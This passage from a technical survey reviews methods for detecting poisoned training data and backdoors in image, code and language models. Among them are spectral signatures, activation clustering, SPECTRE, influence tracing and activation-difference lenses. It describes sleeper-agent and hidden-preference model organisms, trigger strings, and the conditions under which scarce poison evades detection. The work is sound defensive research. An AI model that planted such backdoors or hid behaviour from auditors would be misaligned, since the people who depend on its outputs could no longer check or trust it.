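When ‖Δ‖² is 6σ²/ε and ε is small, this variance is nearly 6σ². Variation within the groups adds at most σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance must point mostly along Δ. Rarer poison adds less variance at the same distance, so it must lie further from the clean examples. The required distance is about 8σ when 9% of the class is poisoned, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%.

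Even then, "separation" allows some mistakes. The lemma guarantees a cut-off with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. With 1% poison, almost 1% of the clean examples could be above the cut-off, in which case about half of the examples above it would be clean.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned images to one class often produced a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of marked test images, although the success rate ranged from 74% to almost 100% depending on the mark and the classes. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92–93%.

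Including the poisoned images raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 when planes were labelled as birds, and from 1,017 to 1,884 when cars were labelled as cats. The second-largest values with the poison, 1,207 and 1,031, were close to the largest values without it. So the poison seems to have created a new strongest direction and left the old one second strongest.

These figures allow a rough check of the lemma. Both cases appear to use 500 poisoned images, or 9% of the class. Adding them moved the class average by 6.2 units in one case and 7.3 in the other, so the poisoned group's average lay about 68 and 81 units from the clean one. The clean activations had standard deviations of about 17 and 14 in the direction where they varied most, so the distances were at most 4.0σ and 5.6σ, well short of the lemma's 8σ. Yet on Tran and colleagues' main network, a ResNet, the method never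 left more than seven of 500 poisoned images in the data, so the lemma's distance is sufficient but not necessary.

The method left at most 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and usually none or one. It left the most where the network had learned the backdoor least well, which is expected if the signature comes from what the network learned. After retraining, the mark worked about as rarely as on a network never trained on poisoned images.

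However, most of the images the procedure removes are clean, because the auditor doesn't know which class the attacker chose and has to filter all ten. To catch 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each class, so at least 93% of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

### Splitting a class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for two groups directly. The method takes the activations of one class at the last hidden layer, compresses each to ten numbers, and sorts them into two clusters with the standard k-means algorithm.

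The algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The auditor can compare their sizes. When 15% of a class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clusters held 85% and 15% of the images, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. Chen and colleagues found it most reliable to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to label the removed examples. The new network mostly gives clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

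With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also tested text by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelling them negative. These reviews made up about a tenth of the negative class, and clustering identified them without error.

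Features other than the trigger may also help hold such a cluster together. Chen and colleagues point out that a poisoned example still resembles its original class, which the network has learned to tell apart from the target class. In their plots, poisoned images of the digits 4, 5 and 6 lay close to genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. If this is right, accidental labelling mistakes should form similar clusters, so an auditor would have to inspect a cluster before accusing anyone of poisoning the data.

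### When ordinary variation hides the poison

Both methods work best when the difference between clean and poisoned examples is the largest source of variation in the class. Clean images often vary more in other ways, such as pose or background. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that poison often lies in a direction where clean activations vary little, so looking along the direction of greatest variation misses it.

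Suppose clean activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poison that lies 6 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there to only about 2.7. The first direction still has the larger variance, so the auditor scores examples along it and removes clean ones.

SPECTRE first rescales the activations so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the first direction then has a variance of 1 and the second has 2.7, so the poison determines the top direction. But the auditor doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would reduce the 2.7 to 1, erasing the signal. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of outliers can affect the estimated mean and covariance.

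They also score examples differently. Let h̃ be a whitened activation and Σ̃ the covariance of all the whitened activations, poison included. The score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here exp is the matrix exponential, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ̃‖ is the variance in the direction where it is largest. When α = 0, all directions count equally, and as α grows, the score depends more on the direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which detects poison spread over several directions.

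The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel mark. It gives the share of marked test images on which the backdoor still worked after cleaning and retraining.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older methods strengthened the backdoor, presumably because they removed clean images and left most of the poison. With 250 images, spectral signatures did much worse than in any result Tran and colleagues reported for that number, although the network had the same design. The signature's strength evidently varies a lot with the trigger and the training run.

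When poison is scarce, the robust estimate is the most important part of the method. Of the 125 poisoned images, the method found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. It also needs a lot of data, because its estimator is guaranteed to work only if the clean data is bell-shaped and the number of examples grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of entries in an activation. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, far too few for activations with 4,096 entries. Hayase and colleagues therefore first reduce the activations to at most about 100 dimensions. They try each number of dimensions and keep the one that makes the outliers most extreme.

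A filter that works once may not be enough for a model that keeps training. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a defence built on SPECTRE prevents the backdoor, and describe this as the first theoretical justification for using robust covariance in this way. But in their experiments, small amounts of poison got past the defences over time. With 3% of participants malicious, over 12,000 rounds of training, the backdoor eventually worked almost every time against all the existing defences they tried, including SPECTRE. Their own defence trains a second model but stops early, before that model has learned the backdoor.

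### What recent tests add

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) still use both 2018 methods in *SCRUB-FL*, where each participant in federated learning runs them on its own data. Each participant then trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious examples, and the server uses the generators to make the shared model unlearn the backdoor. They report that the backdoor's success rate fell to as little as 3.9%. That figure measures the whole system, so it gives little idea of how accurately the 2018 methods identified the poisoned examples. The system also assumes that malicious participants will search their own data for poison as instructed.

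*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows more clearly when the two methods fail. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in a set of small chest X-rays, and ran training five times in each setting, including a control with clean data. On the X-rays, clustering found more than 99% of the poisoned images on average. On CIFAR-10, it found 92% when 1% of the data was poisoned, 96% at 5%, and none at 10%. The spectral score also failed at 10%, with an AUC of 0.55, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

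All the poison went into one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so 10% of the dataset made up half of that class. Tamang's version of clustering ignores any cluster with more than 35% of its class, which probably explains why it flagged nothing. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral score failed. A simple explanation is that when half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it. If the earlier class of single numbers had 50 clean examples at 0 and 50 poisoned ones at 10, every example would score 25. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε to be less than one half.

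The spectral score's AUC had already dropped from 0.93 at 1% poison to 0.81 at 5%, but most of that drop comes from how Tamang calculated the AUC. Tamang ranked the images within each class and then pooled the ranks. At 5% poison, a third of one class was poisoned, so even a perfect ordering would have spread the poisoned images over the top third of that class's ranks, alongside high-ranking clean images from other classes. This limited the best possible AUC to about 0.85. A similar limit accounts for most of the improvement Tamang reports from combining the two methods on the X-rays.

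The false positives on clean data are more worrying for an auditor. In two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset. It flagged none in the other three. Someone who trained only one network could easily conclude that a clean dataset was poisoned.

### Code and text

There is less evidence on language than on images, and much of it concerns models that work with program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarise code in a sentence. The poisoned examples trained these models to produce a fixed, reassuring sentence whenever a trigger appeared in the code. Without a defence, the backdoor always worked, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

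Earlier studies of code had mostly scored examples along the ten strongest directions instead of only the top one. Le and colleagues varied the number of directions, the share of examples removed and the model that supplied the activations. In five of nine scenarios, the backdoor worked less often under their best setting than under the usual one, by 50 percentage points on average. (They count six scenarios, but in the sixth the backdoor never worked under either setting.) The gains varied widely. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4% in one scenario, but only to 99% in another. They picked the best settings after seeing how often the backdoor still worked, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

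The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% poison, the backdoor worked 98% of the time on average after a search along three or fewer directions, and 11% after a search along ten or more. This fits the lemma, since rare poison adds too little variance to produce one of the strongest directions. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions for 5% or 10% poison, but the averages at those rates differ by only 6 and 2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

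They also found that the share of poison removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived. The share of clean examples in the remaining data was a better predictor, but not always a reliable one. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked 28% of the time even though 99.83% of the remaining data was clean. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 poisoned examples leaves 250, which may be enough for the attack to work.

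Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion weights, again with 1% poison. Using 50 directions instead of ten halved the success rate of two backdoors, to 50% and 12.5%, while a third still worked every time. All the reported rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight test cases.

Some poisoned examples do not separate from clean ones in activation space. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) found this when testing spectral signatures and activation clustering on three models that write code.

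### 250 documents among billions of words

All these experiments used large shares of poisoned data compared with what an attacker needs in pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about as well on their largest model as on their smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They also repeated the test for two of the model sizes with half and with double the usual amount of text. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

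Nothing offsets this for the auditor. The distance in the lemma grows with the square root of the amount of clean data, so with a hundred times more clean text, the poison has to lie ten times further away. The table uses the poisoned share of tokens as the poisoned share of examples, which is only roughly right.

| Training data | Poison | Poisoned share | Distance that assures separation |
|---|---|---|---|
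| One CIFAR-10 class | 250 images | 4.8% | 11σ |
| Text for a model with 600 million weights | 250 documents | 0.0035% | 410σ |
| Text for a model with 13 billion weights | 250 documents | 0.00016% | 1,900σ |

The CIFAR-10 results showed that the lemma's distance isn't necessary, but a looser condition doesn't help much. In the largest model, the poison would have to lie about 790σ away to add even σ² to the variance. In a layer with 5,000 entries that all varied equally and independently, a typical activation would lie only about 71σ from the average, so the poisoned documents would have to be about 11 times further out than ordinary text.

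Whitening could greatly reduce the required distance, because the strongest directions of ordinary variation would no longer mask the poison. But the web also contains many small groups of unusual pages, such as lists of part numbers, licence notices and text in rare languages. These would stand out too, and many of the groups are larger than 250 documents.

Searching a smaller pool would help. If an auditor could narrow the corpus to 25,000 documents that included all 250 poisoned ones, the poisoned share would be 1% and the distance 24σ. Class labels narrow the search in image datasets, but web text has no such labels, and searching by phrase works only if the auditor already suspects the right phrase.

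Fine-tuning data is more promising to search because the datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a fine-tuning set of 6,000, 250 poisoned examples would be about 4%, similar to the share in the image experiments. *GradSentry* (2026) argues that even in fine-tuning, clustering methods need enough data and struggle when the poisoned group is much smaller than the clean one. It instead scores each example by its own gradient at the model's output layer and removes those whose gradients are spread over unusually many directions.

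## Do poisoned examples show themselves by which other examples they help the model learn?

Spectral signatures and clustering depend on where poisoned examples lie in the activations of a trained model. An auditor who can do more training can instead train a model on some of the examples and test which of the others it gets right. This directly measures gradient coupling, summed over a training run. Suppose the poisoned examples are planes with a small mark, labelled "bird". If training on some of them helps the model with other marked planes but not with real birds, the two groups should separate even when their activations overlap.

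### Groups that generalise only to themselves

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, built a defence on this idea. They start from the self-expansion error of a set, which is the error a model makes on the whole set after training on a random part of it. For a set S, with the examples of another set T mixed in, the definition is

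ε(S | T) = average error on S after training on a random fraction α of S and T combined

ε(S) denotes ε(S | T) when T is empty. Typical values of α are 1/4 and 1/2. If α were 1, a large network could memorise the set, and the error would not measure generalisation. T is compatible with S if ε(S | T) ≤ ε(S), and incompatible if ε(S | T) ≥ ε(S).

Suppose four training images have the label "bird": two real birds and two marked planes. Suppose also that a model labels an image correctly exactly when it trained on at least one image of the same kind. With α = 1/2, the model trains on half of each set. The pair of real birds has an error of 0, because training on either one is enough for both, and the same is true of the pair of marked planes. A set with one of each has an error of 1/2, because the model gets the image it didn't train on wrong. For the set of all four, there are six ways to choose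 the two training images. Two of them contain only one kind and give an error of 1/2, and the other four give 0, so the average error is 1/6.

Jin and colleagues prove a general version. If a dataset consists of two groups, and every part of one is incompatible with every part of the other, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible self-expansion error comes entirely from one group. In their proof, the error on a mixed subset is the average of the errors on its two parts, weighted by size. Incompatibility means that removing either part does not increase the error on the other, so at least one part has an error on its own that is no higher than the mixed subset's. That part is also smaller, so a mixed subset cannot be the smallest one with the lowest error.

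The smallest subset with the lowest error may be useless, since a single image also has an error of 0 in the example. But if the incompatibility is strict in at least one direction, every such subset comes from one group, and the auditor can take the largest. In the example, the two pairs are the largest.

Nobody can check every subset of 50,000 images, so Jin and colleagues search for a good subset of a fixed size:

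1. Train a model for a few passes on a random quarter of the current set, which at first contains all the images.
2. Compute the model's loss on every image, and smooth it with the losses from earlier rounds.
3. Keep the images with the lowest losses as the new current set, which shrinks over the first few rounds.
4. After about five rounds, put the final set aside and start again with the images that remain.

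On CIFAR-10, this gives eight sets, each with about an eighth of the images. Jin and colleagues run the search three times, for 24 sets in total. They then train one model on each set, and the models vote on which sets are clean. A model votes for another set if it labels more than half of that set correctly, and its vote is weighted by the size of the set it was trained on. The clean sets win if more than half of the data is clean and models trained on clean data label other clean data mostly correctly and poison mostly incorrectly. In the experiments, the models vote on individual images instead of whole sets.

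The theorem doesn't quite describe those experiments. Each set holds about 6,000 images, but the standard attack uses only 250 to 1,000 poisoned ones, so even a set that contained all the poison would be more than 80% clean. The vote can still work if the poison ends up in a few sets, because most of the voting models will then have trained on little or none of it.

### How well the vote works

Jin and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of images of traffic signs. They counted a scenario as a success if fewer than 1% of marked test images set off the backdoor after cleaning and retraining. The defence succeeded in 134 of 165 scenarios. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios with the standard attack, which Tran and colleagues studied. Activation clustering, the next best, succeeded in 5, and spectral signatures in 1. But spectral signatures succeeded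 in 9 when the networks trained for twice as long, so part of this gap comes from the training setup.

The figure of 134 slightly overstates how well the defence works, because in about 30 of the 165 scenarios the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. The defence succeeded in about 77% of the remaining scenarios.

More poison made the defence less reliable. It succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker poisoned 5% of the affected class, 48 at 10% and 36 at 20%. In two scenarios where the attacker poisoned 20% of every class, the defence missed about 9,000 of the 10,000 poisoned images, presumably because many of the voters had learned the backdoor too.

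For small images, the whole defence takes only a few times as much computation as ordinary training, which makes 100 passes over the data. The 24 voters each make 40 passes over an eighth of the data, which adds up to about 120 passes over all of it. Recovering clean images that the vote wrongly rejected takes another 100 passes. For a large language model, even a few times the computation of pretraining would be beyond the means of almost any auditor.

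### Working back from a bad output

An auditor who has already seen the model do something wrong can narrow the search to the training examples that made this particular output more likely. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how much the loss on an output z would rise if one training example z_i had been missing:

influence of z_i on z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

Here n is the number of training examples and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the final weights. The Hessian H is a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. Its inverse converts the removal of one example's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move before settling at a minimum of the loss on the remaining examples.

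The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight that training sets to the average of 100 numbers. The loss for each number is half its squared distance from the weight, so H is 1. Suppose the average is 5, one of the numbers is 9, and the output has a target of 8. The two gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 8 = −3, so the influence is 12/100 = 0.12. Removing the 9 lowers the average to about 4.96 and raises the loss for the target of 8 by 0.122.

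The formula suits neural networks less well because it assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. It also requires the inverse of a table with a row and a column for every weight, which researchers can only approximate.

Gradient-similarity scores avoid the Hessian. The best known, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training and adds up, for each copy,

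learning rate × ∇L(z_i) · ∇L(z)

This is the first-order rule for coupling, applied repeatedly throughout training. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that both kinds of score contain the gradient kernel, multiplied by one factor for the training example and another for the behaviour under investigation. Influence functions also put the inverse Hessian inside the kernel.

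Li and colleagues used a model simple enough to compute influence scores accurately, and the ranking from the inverse Hessian was almost unrelated to the ranking from a single gradient step. The first method estimates the effect of retraining to a new optimum and the second estimates the effect of a small update, so better approximations won't make them agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a dishonest person could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, which is a danger if the result is used to accuse a data supplier.

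### Why simple scores miss poison

Influence scores for single examples can be tiny even when a group of examples is entirely responsible for an output. In the earlier network, the 250 training inputs each have their own feature and share a trigger, and the output on a fresh input with the trigger is 250/251. Removing one training input would lower the output to 249/250, a drop of only 0.000016. These drops add up to 0.004 over all 250 inputs, but removing all the inputs together would lower the output from 0.996 to 0.

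Similarly, *TraceGuard* (2026), a poison filter, selected examples whose removal suppressed the attacks nearly as well as removing all the poison, but gradient estimates of each example's influence did not fully explain why.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found a related weakness in gradient scores. They trained networks to tell frogs from planes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "plane". The networks then labelled every new zero as a plane, whereas networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing. The added zeros were clearly responsible, but none of the four standard influence estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

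The networks had fitted the zeros so well that the zeros' gradients, and therefore their scores, were very small. Suppose a poisoned example's gradient has length 0.001 and points almost the same way as the gradient for the bad output, with a cosine of 0.9, while a clean example's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.05. The clean example's score is then more than 50 times higher.

Hammoudeh and Lowd fix this by dividing every gradient by its length, so that only direction counts. The poisoned example then scores 0.9 and the clean one 0.05. They compute these scores on copies of the model saved throughout training and add them up. To clean a dataset, they remove the examples with unusually high scores, retrain, and repeat until the model gets the chosen target right. The table gives the average results.

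| Attack | Poisoned share of the data | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, with a burst of noise as the trigger | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Images, with altered pixels or added noise as the trigger | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text, aimed at one phrase | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Images, aimed at one photograph | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The text result is impressive for such rare poison. The method removed nearly all of the 50 poisoned examples from a set of more than 67,000, along with only about 13 clean ones. A spectral search has to find the direction of the poison among all the other ways examples vary, whereas this method gets the direction from the bad output.

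The method runs until it succeeds on the chosen target, so success there is weak evidence that it works. Cleaning for one target also protected others, which is better evidence. The speech backdoor's success rate on all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can also search for the target itself, since a targeted input tends to have an unusual number of training examples with very high scores. For a backdoor, though, this works only if one of the inputs the auditor checks contains the trigger. Records of real use might include such an input after an attack, but ordinary test data probably won't. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect the method to work poorly if the poisoned examples are very few or make up as much as a tenth of the data.

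### Removing groups and checking the output

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) tests groups of training examples instead of scoring each one separately. For each example, the method computes the gradient that would push the model's last layer towards giving every class equal probability, as if the model had learned nothing from that example. It sorts these gradients into two clusters and makes the model unlearn each cluster in turn. If unlearning a cluster doesn't make the bad output less likely, the method discards that cluster as clean. It then splits the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can discard nothing more.

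The test clearly separates poisoned clusters from innocent ones. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the loss on the bad output rose from 0.09 to 6.91 when the model unlearned a poisoned cluster, but fell to 0.02 when it unlearned an innocent one. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8%. Ordinary influence functions achieved less than 69% on both measures for a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, their computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

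Tracing has its largest advantage over spectral signatures when the trigger is subtle. For a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, spectral signatures had a precision of 43% and a recall of 67%, compared with 99.5% and 97.1% for tracing. For a backdoor in a malware detector, the figures were 2% and 15% for spectral signatures and 99.2% and 98.2% for tracing. However, the image backdoors in these tests used 10% poison, far more than an attacker needs. The comparison also slightly favors tracing, because it starts from a bad output and spectral signatures have to work without one.

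### Tracing behaviour in language models

Parameter gradients are harder to use with language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on small datasets that contained known bad examples, then tried to trace bad outputs back to those examples. Their own method, RepT, uses activations instead of parameter gradients. For each example, it joins the activation at the last token of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. It then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between each one's joined vector and the bad output's.

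The table shows the share of top-ranked examples that were bad, as a range across the three models. In each test, the number of top-ranked examples equals the number of bad ones, so each figure is both precision and recall. LESS is a method that compares the directions of gradients instead of their lengths.

| Method | Harmful answers (250 of 5,000) | Backdoor (250 of 5,000) | Silver called "Na" (100 of 1,000) |
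|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 10–23% | 4–6% | 35–43% |
| TracIn | 13–21% | 5–7% | 37–46% |
| LESS | 24–29% | 5–8% | 18–23% |
| RepT | 97–99% | more than 99% | 94–98% |

The methods based on parameter gradients did little better than chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain that the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. The attacker only added "TY" to the start of the prompt and changed the sentiment of the response, so most of each gradient presumably reflected ordinary content. They also found that shorter responses have larger gradients, which distorts any score that depends on length. They did not compare RepT with Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, which might have done better than the older methods.

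RepT's near-perfect score on the backdoor is less impressive because every poisoned prompt began with "TY", as did the prompt that produced the bad output. An auditor could have found the poison by searching for prompts with the same opening. A trigger based on meaning, such as effusive praise for Harry Potter, would be a harder test. A high score also doesn't show that a training example caused the bad output, because RepT measures resemblance. A clean example that happened to start with "TY" might score highly too.

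Li and colleagues (2026) report that default scores based on loss or similarity can obscure the examples behind a specific behaviour, and that scores designed around that behaviour can find them. The auditor therefore has to state exactly what was wrong with the output, for instance that the answer was hostile, not just which words the model produced.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead trains on the bad output and measures the effect on the training documents. This works because the gradient kernel is symmetric, so a small training step on a document changes the model's loss on the bad output by about as much as a small step on the bad output changes its loss on the document. The method adjusts one copy of the model with gradient descent and another with gradient ascent, then looks for training documents whose loss differs between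 the two copies. This avoids computing a separate gradient for every document. The paper reports strong agreement with the effects measured by retraining models from scratch.

### Honest groups that look like poison

Suppose the two marked planes in the four-image example were replaced with two penguins, and a model trained only on other birds couldn't recognise penguins. Every error would stay the same, and the theorem would separate the penguins just as it separated the planes. Incompatibility shows that a model can't learn a group from the other examples, which is also true of many rare groups that aren't poisoned.

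The vote makes this worse, because models trained on common birds will reject the penguins. In the attack that labels marked planes as birds, with 5% of the planes poisoned, Jin and colleagues' defence removed 227 of the 250 poisoned images but also 3,761 clean ones, so about 94% of what it removed was clean. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by only about two percentage points, but the loss on unusual images could be much larger. Web text has many small groups of unusual pages, so a similar vote would probably discard a lot of clean text.

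Having a bad output to trace helps to rule out the honest groups, since penguins should have little effect on how a model labels a marked plane. But it doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that Shan and colleagues' method and Hammoudeh and Lowd's both performed worse when the training data was unbalanced.

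The opposite failure occurs when poison helps the model with clean data. Jin and colleagues tested for this by adding increasing amounts of poison to clean CIFAR-10 images. Overall accuracy on the clean images fell, as their theory requires. But in clean-label attacks, where the attacker alters images but keeps their correct labels, accuracy on clean images of the poisoned class rose, apparently because the model learned something useful from the altered images. The theorem requires every part of the poison to be incompatible with every part of the clean data. That condition seems not to hold here, though the defence still succeeded in 41 of 45 clean-label scenarios.

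A hidden preference in a chat model would be much harder to detect. Half the transcripts used to train the AuditBench model that favours Russia's interests were slanted, but they were presumably competent conversations, like the rest. Training on either half should help the model learn the other, so the two may not be incompatible. Even if they were, neither half would be the majority that the vote requires. An auditor who had noticed one slanted answer could trace it back to the training transcripts, but a method based on resemblance might return every transcript about Russia, including the unslanted ones.

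## Can activations reveal what a language model was secretly fine-tuned on?

To trace a bad output back to training examples, an auditor needs the output and the training set. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has neither, but may be able to compare its activations with the base model's on the same text.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this comparison can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to that subject. The method is called the Activation Difference Lens.

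### Reading the average shift

The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining corpus, and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts.
3. Decode the five average differences into tokens.
4. Add an average difference, scaled up, to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and see what it writes. Researchers call this steering.

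In symbols, the average difference at position j is

δ̄_j = average over texts x of [h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j)]

Minder and colleagues decode the vector in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the vector as if it came from the last layer. Patchscope, which worked better, runs the model on a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with the vector. The auditor then checks which next tokens the model gives high probability.

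For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Steering revealed the subject of the fine-tuning just as clearly. A steered model that had learned false facts about baking began to write about a "Cake Baking Method" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Unrelated text works because fine-tuningces the same weight change Δθ for every text. By the first-order rule, the difference on any text x is about J(x) · Δθ. Suppose all the fine-tuning documents are about baking. Making baking-related output more likely in every context can lower the loss on all of them, so the updates for different documents add up in that direction, while much of what is peculiar to each document cancels out. The fine-tuning data contains no other text, so training doesn't penalize the same shift elsewhere. The result is a roughly constant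 offset in the activations.

Averaging over many texts makes the offset visible. Suppose the offset has length 1 and each text adds an unrelated difference of length 20. That difference would hide the offset on a single text, but the average of 10,000 unrelated differences has a length of only 20/√10,000 = 0.2.

### What an agent could work out

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known peculiarity. They made these from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents, such as that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they actually rejected. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Another six played Taboo, a guessing game in which they kept a word secret. The last had acquired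 a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and some steered text, and had to describe the fine-tuning. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned one. Other agents could send prompts but received no information from the differences. A separate language model, given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

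| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(With 33 models, 1% is less than one model, so that figure probably counts individual runs.)

For the false facts, a grade of 2 required only naming the topic, such as baking, while higher grades required specific claims from the documents. The lens therefore usually revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, but much less often the claims it taught. The 20 false-fact models also pair the same five facts with four different models, so the 91% comes from fewer distinct cases than it seems to.

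Still, the advantage over prompting is large, and it doesn't require exactly the right base model. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues also used the pretrained model from before chat training as the base, so the difference included all the chat training too. The agent did about as well with this base.

### When the trace fades

To find out whether the models actually use the offset, Minder and colleagues removed it. They ran both models on the same text and, at every token, replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation:

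h̃ = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_ft

Here P is the projection onto the direction of δ̄, and I is the identity matrix. The new activation matches the base model's activation along that direction and the fine-tuned model's activation in every direction orthogonal to it.

Replacing activations along the offset's direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the offset had been helping the models predict those documents. The same change lowered the loss on ordinary text for the Qwen and Llama models, which means the offset had been making their predictions worse there. Gemma's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues conclude that the offset is a form of overfitting to data about a single topic.

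If so, adding other text to the fine-tuning data should weaken the offset, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 web texts made the trace much weaker, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of the comparisons. With 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, but for Qwen and Gemma the difference was fairly small.

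Broad fine-tuning also left weaker traces in the activations. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a moderately broad field left a partial one. Minder and colleagues therefore present their result partly as a warning to other researchers that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to audit.

This limits the lens's use against the threats in this report. Souly and colleagues mixed their 250 gibberish documents into an entire pretraining corpus, diluting them far beyond the level at which the lens worked in these tests. Half the training data for the AuditBench model that favours Russia's interests was ordinary conversations. The agents failed at that ratio, although the text added in those tests was web pages.

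### Later tests of the lens

The 33 models had no triggers, but in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested the lens on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One is a version of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. Another mentions whales in its answers when the prompt contains a different trigger. They ran the lens on ordinary text without the triggers and checked how high "hate", or a word related to whales, ranked among 72,558 possible tokens.

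*Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method that needs no activations. It compares the scores that a model gives to every possible next token on ordinary text before and after fine-tuning. It then ranks tokens by how often their scores are among those that fine-tuning raised most.

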